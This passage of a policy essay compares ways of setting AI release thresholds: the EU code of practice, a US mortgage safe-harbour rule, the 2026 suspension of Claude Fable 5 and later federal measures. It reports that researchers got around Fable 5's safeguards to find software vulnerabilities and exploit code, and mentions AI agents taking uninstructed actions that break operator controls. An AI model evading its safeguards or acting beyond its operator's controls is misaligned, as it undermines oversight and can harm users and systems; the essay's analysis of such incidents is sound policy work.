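Signing the code gives a developer only partial protection. The act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European technical standards, which didn't exist when the code came out. Until those standards exist, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information.

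The benefit is worth having because European fines are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting them.

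The code also limits how vague a threshold can be. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and allow a safety margin. They choose the levels themselves, but must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. A lenient threshold is therefore, in principle, riskier for a developer in Europe than in California.

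Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act but has given up an easier way to prove compliance.

### The 43% mortgage rule

Economists have measured the effect of a legal safe harbour in American mortgage lending. After the financial crisis, Congress required lenders to make a reasonable effort to check that borrowers could repay, and let borrowers sue lenders that didn't. From January 2014, a lender was largely protected from such lawsuits if the loan was a "qualified mortgage". One condition was that the borrower's total debt payments were no more than 43% of income. Lenders could still make loans above 43%, but they had to accept the legal risk.

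In a 2020 paper, Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon studied how lenders responded to the 43% limit. They focused on jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, because loans that those companies could buy were exempt.

Lenders charged only slightly more for jumbo loans above the 43% line, adding 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points to the interest rate. The effect on the number of loans was much larger. Out of every 100 loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the line, the rule eliminated roughly 15 and made roughly 17 smaller relative to the borrower's income, while roughly 68 went ahead much as before.

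Many lenders evidently preferred to avoid the riskier side rather than charge more for it. The fall was steepest among lenders that relied on outside firms to find borrowers and prepare the loans, perhaps because these lenders trusted the paperwork less. Similarly, a frontier developer that depends on other companies to deploy its models might be more cautious than one that deploys them itself.

Loans bunched at or just below 43% because borrowers who would otherwise have borrowed more reduced their debt, so the bunching was mostly a sign of restraint. The results don't show whether lenders also became less careful with borrowers who had always been below the line, as they seem to have been with borrowers whose credit scores were just above 620.

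The mortgage rule created a new legal risk for all lenders and exempted loans below 43%, so lending above that line became less attractive. The early version of SB 813 would have reduced existing liability for certified developers and left it unchanged for everyone else. It might have encouraged developers to get certified, but it would have given uncertified ones no new reason to hold back a release. To get the restraint seen in mortgage lending, lawmakers would probably have to make releases above a threshold legally riskier than they are now.

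A threshold that changes behaviour may still do little to reduce the danger it is meant to address. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that this kind of reduction in borrowing would have lowered defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. Lenders could also measure their threshold much more easily than AI developers can, because they could calculate the 43% ratio from a borrower's income and debts.

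### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government got a model withdrawn without any published threshold. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

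Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

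The letter gave no details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned more and described the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

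Anthropic reported that several weaker models it tested, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This marginal-risk argument is fairly strong if the tests were sound, though Anthropic ran them itself. The company also stressed that its own teams and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this work didn't prevent the order.

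The legal basis was export control rules, which let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. Lawfare considered the legal framework for this letter at least plausible on its face.

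Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises doubts about the letter, which cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt never sees its weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't the same as releasing it.

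The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this probably would not be enough, because the same rules exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

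To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block a larger number of harmless coding requests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company agreed to look for security problems and fix them, work on standards for later models and alert the government to malicious use. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Public access resumed on 1 July.

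The order therefore took a model from every user and led to stricter safeguards, which is more than any nonbinding threshold has visibly done to a model already on sale. But it was much less predictable, because a developer couldn't have read a document beforehand and learned what to change. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), observed that the order rested on no formal testing process or "agreed-upon thresholds" for when a model is too dangerous to release.

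Other companies may still have become more cautious because they now knew that the government could act within days, but some of that caution could go into pleasing officials instead of making models safer. Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so that companies and governments would know which ones need urgent action. The Frontier Model Forum later published a similar draft, which rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak gets the lowest rating for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, so Amazon's technique would probably have scored low if Anthropic's account is right.

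### Secret federal standards and a public accord

The June executive order created federal standards that the public can't see. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a review period before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still confidential on 10 September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose a review's results or whether one had taken place.

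De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep its testing methods secret. It has done this for decades with encryption, where export rules specified key lengths that companies could check for themselves. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* treats the secrecy as less of a problem, arguing that officials don't yet have much of a method to hide and that the reviews mainly give the government an early look at capabilities it might want to use or defend against.

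A secret threshold can still influence a developer if officials disclose it to them. De Mooy mentions a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during this period, which may be an example. But a secret threshold can't create public pressure, because outsiders don't know when a developer has crossed it. A developer also can't use it as much of an excuse after an accident, so the safe-harbour effect should be weak.

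The White House took a more public but looser approach on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The single page asks each company for four things, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

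- controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor

The accord doesn't appear to specify how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back. A company could adopt all four layers and still release the same models on the same dates. The auditor might still affect releases, since the voluntary environmental standard with outside audits did better than the one without. Much depends on whether the auditor can publish its findings and what standard it applies.

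The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually lead to a common threshold. Such coordination carries some legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. The accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains many of the same ideas.

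No federal body appears to have published a capability threshold for releases since the accord. The closest thing is a list of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 16 October. The practices cover incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break their operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies advise companies to assess the risks before training or testing such agents, and to start or resume only when their leaders are satisfied. Each company still decides for itself what is good enough, as OpenAI did when it decided to resume work on Astra.

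California could still give the list some legal force. The list includes practices for reporting incidents, so the state could designate it under SB 53 if it is strict enough. Trump has also asked a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, so any federal thresholds it recommends may not appear until February 2027.
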